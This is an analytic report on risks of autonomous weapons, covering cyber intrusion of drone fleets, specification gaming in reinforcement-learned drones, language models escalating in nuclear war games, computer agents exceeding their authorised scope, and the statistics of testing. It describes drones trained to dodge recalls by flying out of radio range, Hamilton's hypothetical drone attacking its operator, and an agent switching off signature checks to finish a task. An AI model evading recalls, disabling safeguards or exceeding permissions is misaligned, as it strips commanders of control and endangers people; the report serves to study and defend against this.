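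Methods for testing the AI itself are less mature. In October 2024 the assessment programme joined an event that set attacking and defending AI systems against each other, and in fiscal 2025 it held three working groups on methods and tools for testing AI. DOT&E says this work is meant to develop its methods, so a weapon could pass a conventional cyber test before anyone had a reliable way to test whether its target recognition had been poisoned.

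Test results can't help commanders who never hear them. In May 2025 a Pentagon official named McKeown said he did not think the combatant commands, which run American operations around the world, really understood how weaknesses in weapons would affect their missions. Breaking Defense reported that his department planned to give them scorecards. A commander deciding whether to send 1,000 drones would need to know whether they have a weakness, how many share it, and what they would do if someone exploited it.

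### What enemies are known to have done

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an enemy taking over an autonomous weapon and redirecting it. In the best-known related incident, Iran captured an American RQ-170, an unarmed surveillance drone, in December 2011 and displayed it nearly intact.

An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's communications, which made it switch to autopilot, and then sent false navigation signals that made it land in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction. The engineer's account is possible but unproven. One reason to doubt it is that military navigation receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to fake.

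If the engineer was right, Iran deceived the drone's sensors without needing to enter its software. The case would then illustrate the trade-off, because cutting the link left the drone dependent on another signal that an enemy could attack. If the American officials were right, the case is almost no evidence of how vulnerable drones are to hostile interference. Either way, Iran obtained an advanced aircraft to study.

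Evidence of tampering in the supply chain is weaker still. Olejnik's *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems* cites a Defense Science Board report that mentioned "instances that may have been unsuccessful attacks on critical weapons systems via malicious insertion". Nobody has confirmed these attacks publicly. The paper also cites a Pentagon briefing, declassified in 2021, which disclosed cyber security risks in a guided missile, a missile-warning system, a tactical radio and the B-2 bomber. Americans had found these weaknesses, and the briefing is not evidence that an enemy had used them.

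The absence of confirmed cases is only slightly reassuring. A victim would have good reason to keep a successful intrusion secret, and so would the attacker, who might want to use the same method again. Autonomous weapons are also new enough that enemies have had few chances to attack them. Still, planners can reasonably conclude from the record that intrusion has not been a routine way to defeat weapons, unlike jamming in Ukraine.

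Olejnik, a security researcher, thinks taking over a weapon is far from simple. According to a report he cites from the French military academy at Saint-Cyr, weapons have few points of access and use unusual technology that outsiders do not know well. This argument is reasonable for a fighter aircraft or a missile, but less convincing for a cheap drone with a commercial processor and open-source software, since anyone can buy the same parts and practise on them.

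### Why a larger fleet is a better target

An enemy has to pay for each drone he shoots down, but most of the cost of breaking into the drones' software is a one-time expense. Suppose it costs him $10,000 to shoot down a drone and $5 million to develop an intrusion that would disable every drone of that type. The intrusion is cheaper if he faces more than 500 drones. Against 1,000, for example, shooting them down would cost $10 million, twice as much as the intrusion.

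An attacker would also consider that the intrusion might fail, or that an update might close it before he needs it. If he gave it a one-in-four chance of working, the target fleet would need 2,000 weapons before the intrusion was worth the same $5 million to him. The incentive still grows with the number of identical weapons, so a planner who buys ten times as many drones should not assume that the probability of an attack stays the same.

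AI may make an intrusion cheaper, for example by replacing months of skilled work. If it halved the cost, breaking in would cost as much as shooting at 250 drones rather than 500.

### One thousand weapons

Independent faults and a shared fault can cause the same average number of failures, as in the earlier example of 10,000 attacks. Suppose an army has 1,000 autonomous drones, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on the day it is needed. If the faults are independent, the army should expect one failure, and the chance of ten or more is roughly one in ten million.

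If instead the only danger is a 1-in-1,000 chance each day that an enemy has got into the software all 1,000 weapons run, the expected loss is again one weapon a day, but the army will lose none on 999 days out of 1,000 and all 1,000 on the other day.

The average doesn't show this difference because losing 1,000 drones at once counts the same as losing one on each of 1,000 occasions. The average may be enough for ordering spare parts, but the difference matters to a commander, who can fight with 999 drones but not with none. The standard deviation, a common measure of how far results stray from their average, shows the difference. For *n* weapons that each fail with probability *p*, it is the square root of *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) if the faults are independent, and *n* times the square root of *p* × (1 − *p*) if they are shared. This gives about 1 for the first fleet and 32 for the second.

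The army could buy its drones from four companies, 250 from each, with each company's software written separately. Suppose each company's software has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of intrusion, independently of the others, and the commander needs at least 600 working drones to stop an attack.

| Cause of failure | Expected failures | Chance of losing 250 or more | Chance of having fewer than 600 left |
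|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 1 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Intrusion, one shared program | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Intrusion, four separate programs | 1 | About 1 in 250 | About 1 in 170,000 |

Using four programs instead of one is a good defence against losing the drones, but a doubtful one against having them redirected. The commander can lose any one company's drones and still have 750. However, 250 drones attacking his own troops could be a catastrophe, and using four programs makes an event of that size four times as likely.

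A shared part can undo the benefit of using four companies. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone has tampered with a navigation chip they all use, the army again has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing everything.

### How to keep intruders out, or limit what they reach

Signed updates are among the cheapest defences. The developer uses a secret digital key to produce a signature for each new file, and the drone checks the signature before it installs the file. If someone changes the file on the way, the check fails. A signature shows that the file came from the developer, but not that its contents are sound. In the earlier example, an enemy's helper altered the target images at a subcontractor. If the developer did not notice and signed the file, every drone would accept it. The developer therefore also has to check the images and guard the key, because a thief could use it to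 sign any file.

Security fixes can also arrive too late. Officials from one programme told GAO they were supposed to install fixes within 21 days of release, but fully testing a fix could take months. Some deployed weapons could get fixes only when they returned to particular places. Drones stored in crates at a forward depot would have the same problem, and may enter combat with a weakness that the enemy has read about.

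Separating a weapon's systems limits how far an intruder can go. In 2015 researchers got into a Jeep through a component connected to the internet, then moved through its internal network until they could control the brakes and shut off the engine. A drone's designers can reduce this danger by preventing the radio and video equipment from changing anything in the computer that selects targets, though this makes the drone less convenient to update and perhaps heavier.

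Exercises test whether these measures work and whether people respond well when the measures fail. In an undated summary of its assessments, DOT&E reports that commands "almost always" do better when it tests them again, because each assessment comes with recommendations. In fiscal 2025 it also ran joint events in which attackers and defenders worked together to find weaknesses and fix some of them almost immediately. But commanders were still wary of letting simulated attacks disrupt their training, and generally allowed only controlled, low-impact effects. Their caution is understandable because exercises are expensive, but it gives them little practice in dealing with the loss of a whole fleet of drones.

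Newer Pentagon guidance is based on the assumption that some attackers will get in. A presentation from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre on cyber security, describes the aim as keeping the mission going even after someone has compromised the system. This makes sense for a crewed aircraft, which cannot safely switch itself off in the air, but it could be the wrong aim for an attack drone. If the drone's target file is corrupt, the safest response may be to abandon the mission, although an enemy could then stop every attack by making the drones detect a fault. Designers have to decide which faults should make a drone abandon its mission, and the answer will be different for a drone defending a ship and one searching for enemy guns near a town.

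### The data that would settle it

Testers could measure this trade-off fairly directly by taking two versions of the same drone, one that depends on its link and one that flies alone, and giving red teams of equal skill the same number of weeks to attack each. They would record how often the teams got in, how many drones each intrusion affected, whether the teams could redirect the drones or only disable them, and how long it took anyone to notice. No public report describes such a trial, though the Pentagon may have run one in secret.

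The existing tests would also be more useful if DOT&E published a few figures in the same form every year. These could include the share of weapons that red teams took over, the time the teams were given, and the share of earlier weaknesses that programmes had fixed. If the red teams imitated the same level of attacker each year, the figures would show whether defences had improved when the teams found it harder to get in. DOT&E could publish these figures without identifying any weapon.

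Estimating the chance of intrusion in war would require information that is hard to get, including confirmed cases of tampering at suppliers, which parts and software different weapons share, and why weapons were lost in combat. Ukraine and Russia probably have the most relevant records, because each loses many drones and can examine many of the other's. Neither has much reason to publish those records while the war continues.

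## Can a weapon pursue its goal in a way its commander did not intend?

Researchers have found many examples of specification gaming in video games and simulations, but there appears to be no confirmed public case involving a weapon in service. How much the examples should worry a planner depends on how many decisions the weapon's software makes. Some of the most alarming results come from software outside weapons, such as language models playing war games and agents operating computers.

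### A score that ignores the recall

Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to train a larger drone to hunt guns in a wood. The drone carries four small bombs and flies home afterwards. In the simulator, it gains 10 points for each target it destroys and loses 1 point for each minute in the air. It gets no points for obeying a recall (an order to come home).

Five minutes into a flight, the drone has destroyed one gun and has 5 points. The commander recalls it because friendly infantry are about to enter the wood. The flight home takes three minutes, so if the drone obeys at once, it finishes with 2 points. If it first searches for four more minutes, with an 80 per cent chance of destroying a second gun, it finishes with 6 points on average. Training on this score therefore favours ignoring the recall whenever another minute of searching brings more than a one-in-ten chance of destroying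 a target.

The commander would score the choice differently. If he treats an attack on his own infantry as a loss of 100 points, and ignoring the recall carries a one-in-ten chance of such an attack, then ignoring it is worth −4 to him and obeying it is worth 2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition under which a score is "hackable" if optimising it can reduce the true reward, meaning what the designers want. The weapon's written score fits this definition because ignoring the recall raises it by 4 points while lowering the commander's by 6. According to the same text, most practical scores are hackable to some degree. One of its examples is a drone that earns points for coverage by hovering near its users while draining its battery dangerously.

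An obvious fix is to subtract 20 points whenever the drone ignores a recall it has received. Ignoring a recall then scores −14 on average, so obeying scores better. But the drone can't receive a recall behind a ridge, so a detour there may still improve its score if it adds only one minute to the flight.

| Average score | No recalls | Recall on 1 flight in 10 | Recall on half of flights |
|---|---|---|---|
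| Stay in radio range and obey | 6 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Fly behind the ridge | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Once the simulator sends recalls on more than a quarter of flights, training favours the ridge detour. Developers who send more recalls to teach obedience would therefore strengthen the incentive to take it.

They could instead deduct the 20 points for every recall the drone fails to obey, whether or not it received the order. That would discourage the detour, but it could also train the drone to come home whenever jamming cuts the link, and an army wants autonomous drones largely so that they can keep working when that happens. They could also reward obedience, but with a 10-point bonus, a drone that obeys a recall would finish with 12 points, twice what it would average by completing its search. Training would then favour anything that makes operators send recalls, such as flying straight at friendly vehicles.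 A bonus of exactly 4 points would remove the incentive in this case, but the right figure changes with the chance of finding another gun.

Designers can fix part of the problem without changing the score. A separate program could take control when a recall arrives and fly the drone home, and the search area could exclude places with no radio reception. These are probably better defences than a longer list of penalties, though they also depend on someone anticipating the problem with the ridge.

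The arithmetic shows which behaviour earns more points, but training may not find it. Training makes the drone more likely to repeat actions that scored well, without the drone wanting points or calculating totals. It will not learn to use the ridge if hills in the simulator do not block radio. If the simulator never issues a recall, training cannot reward the drone for obeying one. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) describes a score with four parts. The drone gains points for reaching its target and loses them for entering enemy radar coverage, leaving its assigned airspace or staying under attack too long. None of the parts concerns obeying an order. Another program might handle orders in a real aircraft, so the example shows what such scores look like but is not evidence that the drone would disobey.

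Developers can avoid writing a score by training the software on recordings of human pilots, but then the objective depends on which recordings they choose. If a unit keeps only the videos of its successful strikes, the software will have no examples of a pilot noticing a lorry and breaking off. The software may also learn the wrong cue. If nearly every gun in the recordings stood at the edge of a wood, it might treat any large vehicle beside trees as a gun.

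### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The best-known story about a weapon earning points in a way its trainers did not intend describes events that did not happen. In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone in a simulation that was learning to find and destroy surface-to-air missiles. In his account, the operator sometimes told the drone not to attack, but "it got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. When the trainers began taking off points for that, the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it, according to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn*.

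Hamilton described this as something "we" had done, and news of a killer drone spread quickly. On 2 June the society published a correction, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, saying that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment". He added that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation, but maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

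The story is not evidence of what drones do, because it involved no drone and produced no result. Its reasoning is sound in one respect, which is that attacking the tower follows from the new penalty just as flying behind the ridge does. Both actions prevent an order from arriving, and neither breaks the rule about orders.

For a drone's software to learn to attack its own operator, the simulator would have to let the drone bomb the operator and the communications tower, and stop the operator's orders when it did. The drone would also have to do this by accident often enough for training to reinforce it. Even then, these attacks would raise the drone's score only if it could attack targets unless someone forbade it. If it needed approval before each attack, it could no longer score after destroying the tower. Designers can require approval, but then the drone can't attack when its communications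 are jammed.

Experts who spoke to DefenseScoop disagreed with Hamilton more about whether his scenario was plausible than about the underlying problem. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the scenario could not have happened as described and that the review under DoDD 3000.09 would have caught it. He may be too confident in the review, because the directive does not tell reviewers to examine how developers scored the training. Paul Scharre said such software tends to surprise people by following its instructions literally or exploiting a flaw in its scoring, and rarely because a "higher-level understanding" leads it to turn on its controller. His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it would never lose.

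### What software has done in simulations

The Tetris program is one of many real cases. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen of the accounts were newly documented by the scientists involved. In one account, software playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations to feign success. In another, an AI system got around human oversight of a physical manipulation task.

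The collection separates two ways in which training goes wrong. The score may be flawed, as when the drone gets nothing for obeying a recall, or the simulated world may allow something its designers thought impossible, such as a drone flying through trees. Better scoring does not fix the second problem. Dharna and colleagues mostly left out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour, so the cases are reasonable evidence that the problem comes up in ordinary work, but not of how often, because nobody collects stories about training runs that went as planned. Some of the 26 cases are about welcome discoveries, such as a famous winning move in the board game Go.

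Developers of combat software sometimes anticipate loopholes in the goals they set. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) describes training a simulated aircraft to chase an opponent, lock on and launch a missile. The aircraft gets the final reward only if the missile hits, not if it brings the opponent down by ramming. Rewarding it for destroying the opponent by any means could have favoured collisions, since it already earned points for getting closer.

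The closest public evidence about weapons comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran in 2020. Eight teams entered software that flew simulated F-16s in close combat. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the program from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other teams and then defeated an experienced Air Force pilot five to nil. Against other programs, Heron's software recorded 213 kills and was shot down 16 times.

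Heron's software won largely by flying straight at its opponent, firing, and turning away at the last moment. It sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. American pilots in training normally have to stay 500 feet apart and may not face off head-on. A pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may also fly into the debris.

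The scoring helps to explain the tactic. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator from the viewpoint of the Lockheed Martin team, which came second. An aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping its nose pointed at it from between 500 and 3,000 feet. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500, so it rose from zero at 3,000 feet to its maximum at 500. A head-on attack goes through the range of greatest damage just before the two aircraft nearly collide, and the formula had no penalty for passing too close.

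Whether this was misbehaviour depends on what a commander would have wanted. A commander might accept a small risk of collision in exchange for a kill if the drone was cheap and flying alone, but might not if it was flying beside a crewed fighter. The simulator's score did not include the commander's preference, so it could not be used to decide whether the behaviour was wrong.

Some of Heron's advantage may also have come from the simulator itself. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the competition for DARPA, said the software might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" that the organisers had overlooked, as quoted in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). He had noticed "some peculiar behaviors" in the fight but did not claim to have found such an artefact. The programs also received the opponent's exact position without sensor noise,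 which no aircraft gets in war.

Lockheed's team describes in more detail how changes to the score affected behaviour. Its software had three specialised programs and a selector that chose between them ten times a second. The first program gained points for getting behind the opponent and lost points for coming too close while chasing it. For the other two, the developers replaced the points for position with a term that depended only on where the aircraft's nose pointed. Both learned to attack from any side, including head-on. The developers could predict this behaviour from the formula, and it made the software better at winning.

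All three programs had learned not to fly too low, but the developers also penalised the selector for it, in case it learned to switch between them in a way that brought the aircraft down. This was a sensible precaution, since parts that are safe separately may not be safe together, but the results do not show how much it helped. One version without the selector's penalty lost 3 of its 300 evaluation matches by flying too low. Three versions with the penalty also lost 3 each, while the one the team entered in the final lost none.

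### Language models that play war games

A planning tool advises a headquarters or simulates an enemy, and a person still has to act on what it produces. The recent concern is about language models, the software behind chatbots. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run eight fictional countries in simulated crises. All five models escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Much more capable models have since replaced all five.

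*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tests newer models on the same question by putting GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini through simulated nuclear crises. It rates their moves on a scale that ends at 1,000, a full strategic nuclear exchange. All three made nuclear threats or signals, but they differed widely in how readily they used the weapons. Claude never went above 850. Gemini won some games with conventional weapons alone, but in one game it deliberately chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. When it faced a deadline, GPT-5.2 used at least tactical nuclear weapons in every game.

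GPT-5.2 also reached 1,000 twice, but not by choice. The simulation included accidents that could push a move further up the scale, and these turned its choices of 950 and 725 into all-out war. Of the three nuclear wars, only Gemini's was deliberate. The accidents are realistic in one way, because a commander who picks an extreme option has less room for error. The models never made even a symbolic concession when they were losing.

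It is harder to say whether any of this is goal-directed misbehaviour, because a model that escalates to win a game may be following its instructions. To call it misbehaviour, a researcher would need to compare the model's actions with what a commander actually wanted, and ideally with what officers chose in the same crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a newer test of how models handle escalation and arms control, cites a 2024 comparison of human experts with language models in war games. Researchers would learn more from repeating that comparison with current models than from running more games between models alone.

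These results matter for a staff that asks a model which targets to strike first or how an enemy would respond. If the model tends to recommend escalation when time is short, a weapon that works exactly as ordered could carry out a plan that nobody would have chosen with more time. The results have almost no bearing on the drone over the wood, which is not used to plan nuclear strategy.

### Agents that operate computers

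A software agent can take actions on a computer by itself, such as opening files, changing settings and running programs. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases in which agents did something unsafe that the user had not intended, even though the request was harmless and nobody was attacking the system. It excluded simple slips, such as clicking the wrong button. In one case, a user asked for an account with restricted access, and the agent turned on password login for the whole system, which made the system easier to break into.

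To find such cases, they automatically reworded ordinary requests, watched what the agent did, and reworded them again to make harm more likely while keeping the requests realistic. They started from 361 reworded requests. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, eventually did something harmful for up to 72.5 per cent of the starting requests that involved operating-system tasks. Because the method searches for wording that leads to harm, this figure doesn't measure how often the agent fails in everyday use, but it does show that such wording could often be found. Many of the requests that led to harm also did so with other companies' agents.

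In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that its AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope on other organisations' real computer systems. The incidents happened during evaluations, not in military operations.

NSPM-11 orders national security agencies to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, so similar agents may eventually run on military networks. Suppose an officer tells an agent to have 1,000 drones ready by dawn, but the signature check on 200 of them rejects the new target file. An agent that treated the check as an obstacle could complete its task by switching the check off across the fleet. All 1,000 drones would then accept a file that an enemy had altered. Because the misbehaviour would be the agent's, a planner who examined only the drones' own software would miss it. Denying the agent permission to change security settings would prevent it.

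### Why sceptics are not worried about today's weapons

Sceptics think people apply conclusions from chatbots and video games to weapons that work quite differently. Bareis and Bächle write in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that weapons completely beyond human control are largely "a conceptual possibility rather than an actual military reality". They think popular culture and imagined futures shape what people believe about such weapons, partly because governments classify most of the development.

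The $50 to $100 guidance module on a Ukrainian drone supports this view. It can lose the marked gun and follow a lorry instead, which is dangerous, but it has no mission plan that avoiding a recall could help it carry out. Better images and tracking would address most of its errors.

A test by Gregory Search, a US Air Force test pilot, suggests another reason why designers may keep the software simple. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes how he had learning software fly a simulated F-16 through a tunnel about 1.5 nautical miles long and four wingspans wide. He first deducted points for straying from the centre, then switched to awarding them for passing a series of markers. The software reached the end only some of the time with either of two kinds of neural network, while an ordinary autopilot reached it reliably. Search concluded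 that designers should choose the simplest reliable method that can do the task.

The autopilot had weaknesses too, and sometimes flew into range of enemy missiles when its information about them was out of date. One small study also does not show that learning software will stay unreliable, especially since the AlphaDogfight programs had already beaten expert pilots in simulation. But a planner who can get the same result from a conventional autopilot has little reason to accept the extra uncertainty.

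The sceptics' argument weakens as a weapon makes more of its own decisions. The V2U and the Hornet reportedly find targets by themselves, but outsiders cannot tell whether their software has room to find shortcuts unless they know how the developers built and trained it. Even on a small chip, software that learned from a score when to search, attack and give up would have much more room than a search program made from fixed rules, which might have little.

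Limiting what the weapon can do helps in either case. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that developers of learning robots can never match a robot's behaviour perfectly to human values. They would accept the remaining risk if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment. They were not writing about weapons, and the injuries people might accept from a robot at home are a poor guide to how much harm is tolerable in war. Still, a drone with one warhead and ten minutes of battery is easier to justify on these terms than one that can rearm and return to the wood all week.

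### What would change each side's mind

Sceptics would have good reason to reconsider if developers were already using scores like the one above to train fielded weapons when to attack or break off. Flight logs would be stronger evidence if they showed drones repeatedly drifting into places with no radio reception, although neither the terrain nor their orders explained it. Investigators could then put the drones back in the simulator and check whether the detour earned points. A single strike on a lorry would not be enough, because smoke or spoofing could have caused it.

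If a drone trained in this way behaved well when it had real opportunities to cheat, that would be a reason to worry less about such weapons. Testers who had not written the score used to train it could fly it among ridges, friendly vehicles and decoys, send recalls at awkward moments, and then change the terrain and try again. If it kept obeying over thousands of flights, including in situations its developers had not prepared it for, the risk from that drone would look small.

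It would be useful to measure how many unauthorised actions software agents take per 10,000 ordinary tasks on a copy of a military network, with their normal permissions. A very low rate would suggest that the searches by Jones and colleagues mostly find rare cases. If the rate were high, that would be a reason to keep agents away from the systems that load and update weapons, even if the weapons themselves behaved well.

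## Can testing find rare failures before combat?

Tests can miss a rare failure, and an army can also go to war with a fault it found in training. Both seem to have happened with Patriot, the American air-defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen. The system had already been used in combat in the Gulf War of 1991.

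### How Patriot shot down friendly aircraft

On 23 March a Patriot battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the battery's crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether the dot on the screen was a returning bomber or an Iraqi missile. Another battery later shot down a US Navy F/A-18. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) investigated both cases.

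The sequence began when Patriot's software misclassified two jets that its radar had detected. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no orders to fight aircraft. Both jets would have fallen outside the batteries' role if the software had classified them correctly.

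A radio check should have caught the error. Patriot sends a coded signal to an approaching aircraft, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply. US Central Command blamed a fault in the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within existing rules, according to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*. The task force found that the identification system as a whole had performed very poorly.

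The crews had few other ways to check what Patriot showed them. Its links to other radars, including those on warships and early-warning aircraft, were too weak to give everyone the same view of the airspace, and some batteries had a poor connection even to their own headquarters. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. That makes sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Britain's board of inquiry also reported in 2004 that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the Iraqi threat, and that the crew had trained on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

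People already knew about the identification problem, so more testing would not have solved it. The task force wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a fix, even though the system had performed badly in many training exercises. The ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles was a different problem, because a crew that practises against waves of missiles gets little practice at holding fire among thousands of friendly aircraft.

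Patriot did well at intercepting missiles, the measure its designers cared about most. It engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the task force judged eight of those engagements certain successes and one a probable success. A tester who counted only interceptions would have given it a nearly perfect score, even though it killed three friendly airmen in the same campaign.

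### How many clean flights are enough

Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. To see how hard it is to rule out such a rate in advance, let *p* be the probability that a weapon fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly want 95 per cent confidence, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

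(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean flights, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that a drone fails less than once in 100 flights. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean flights. If one flight fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total to support the same claim.

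| Clean flights | Failure rate they rule out | Time needed at 20 flights a day | Wrong strikes a month still possible at 200,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | 15 days | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 5 months | 200 |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 4 years | 20 |
| 300,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 | 41 years | 2 |

The last column is based on roughly the number of drones Ukraine used each month in 2025. Ruling out a failure rate as high as Patriot's would have taken about 60,000 sorties without a failure, 1.5 times as many as friendly aircraft flew in the whole campaign.

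Testing under this rule is more practical when a mistake does only moderate harm. In the earlier comparison of guided and manual drones, guidance stopped being worthwhile at 0.6 extra unintended engagements per 100 flights if each did 100 times the harm that one hit prevents. About 500 flights without an unintended engagement would rule out a rate that high, and a programme could fly them in a month. If each mistake did 1,000 times the harm that one hit prevents, the programme would need about 5,000 such flights.

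Very small trials prove almost nothing about rare failures. In September's Ukrainian trial, each company had three attempts to score two hits on a moving vehicle. Even if none of a company's three drones had targeted the wrong vehicle, the true rate of that error could have been as high as 63 per cent.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The rule of three assumes that future flights will resemble the trials. Suppose a drone attacks a lorry by mistake on one in 50 flights with smoke, and never otherwise. On the test range, 1 per cent of flights meet smoke, so the drone errs on average once in 5,000 flights. A trial of 1,000 flights then has an 82 per cent chance of producing no errors. At the front, where 30 per cent of flights meet smoke, the same drone makes an average of six errors in every 1,000 flights. That is about twice the upper limit that the rule gives after 1,000 flights without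 an error.

An enemy makes this worse because he can choose the conditions. Suppose a certain pattern of stripes on a lorry's roof makes the drone's software classify it as a gun, and only one lorry in a million has those stripes. No affordable number of random trials will find the fault. But an enemy who discovers it can paint the stripes on as many lorries as he likes, and the software will almost certainly misclassify each one. The planner can't use the average failure rate from the range to predict how the software will classify those lorries.

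Trial results also become less informative when the software changes. If developers retrain the target-recognition model, 30,000 clean flights with the old model do not establish how reliable the new one is. Engineers can argue that some of the evidence carries over, for instance because new target images do not affect the motors, but the argument is weakest for the part they changed. A force that replaces its software every three months would have to fly about 330 clean trials a day to reach 30,000 before the next version.

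Flight tests can measure errors that occur independently on each flight, but they provide almost no estimate of how likely an intrusion is. A thousand flights in one week with the same authentic target file amount to a single trial of whether someone will tamper with that file.

Scharre concluded that better testing can reduce the risk of accidents but never eliminate it, because a complex weapon can interact with its surroundings in too many ways to test them all. He thought operators might be able to manage the risk of very simple autonomous weapons by using them only in limited, controlled settings. This restriction would also help testing, because a narrower setting is easier to reproduce on a test range.

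### Looking for failures instead of waiting for them

A computer can run 30,000 simulated missions far faster than testers can fly real ones. The results are reliable only if the simulator is accurate, so testers need to fly some of the same missions with real drones over similar ground and compare the outcomes. Suppose 200 live flights all match the simulator's predictions. By the rule of three, simulation and reality could still disagree on up to 1.5 per cent of flights. Even if the simulated drone failed once in 10,000 missions, the comparison would show only that the real drone fails on less than about 1.5 per cent of them.

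Simulation is therefore better at finding failures than at proving there are none. If a simulated drone attacks a lorry when smoke crosses its camera's view, testers can light a smoke pot on the range and see whether the real drone does the same. If it does, they have a fault to fix, even if they don't know how often it would occur in combat.

Adversarial test teams also search for faults deliberately, by playing the enemy and trying to make the weapon fail. Suppose a fault appears in one random scene out of 10,000. Testers who fly random scenes need about 7,000 flights for an even chance of seeing it. If a team suspects that lorries near smoke are the problem, and its scenes trigger the fault one time in 50, it needs only about 35 flights. But the testers can't use these flights to estimate *p*, because scenes designed to cause failure are not a fair sample of combat. How much a clean result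 shows also depends on the team's skill, since an enemy who is better at finding faults may discover one that the testers missed.

### Software that overrides a learned controller

Designers can also reduce how much testing has to prove. In a method called run-time assurance, a small conventional program checks the commands of a larger one that has learned its behaviour. Many times a second, the learned controller produces a command, and the checking program calculates where that command would take the aircraft over the next few seconds. If the aircraft would still have room to recover, the command goes through. Otherwise, a simple backup controller pulls up or turns away, then returns control once the danger has passed. Testers can examine the small program thoroughly, and it can stay the same while developers retrain the learned one.

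DARPA used protection of this kind on the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that experimental software could fly it. In September 2023 learned software flew the X-62A in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16. The aircraft could disconnect the software if it went outside set limits, and safety pilots on board could take over, although DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights. Over 21 flights, the developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Even if the software had never changed, 21 flights without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 13 per cent. The flights are good evidence that a team can try out learned software in the air without trusting it, but they do not show that such software rarely fails.

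An override can enforce only those limits that it can measure. An aircraft's instruments give its height and speed, so a program can stop it from hitting the ground. A clock and a position sensor can keep the small attack drone inside its search box and end its search after ten minutes, though the position limit is reliable only if the drone is protected from spoofing. No instrument measures whether a vehicle is a gun or a lorry. If the override needs its own image-recognition software to decide that, testers have a second learned program to test. Run-time assurance therefore protects much better against collisions and straying than against attacks on the wrong target.

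### Fielding in stages

An army can also expand a weapon's use in stages, to limit how much depends on untested claims about its reliability. If a drone has flown *n* missions without a wrong strike, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 3/*n*, so its unit should expect no more than about three wrong strikes in the next *n* missions. A commander could therefore limit each stage to the number of missions already flown. After 100 clean missions on the range, he would allow 100 in combat, then 200, then 400, and he would stop to investigate after any wrong strike. Moving the drone from open fields to a suburb would restart the count. Code that an intruder had set to activate on a particular date could still pass every stage.

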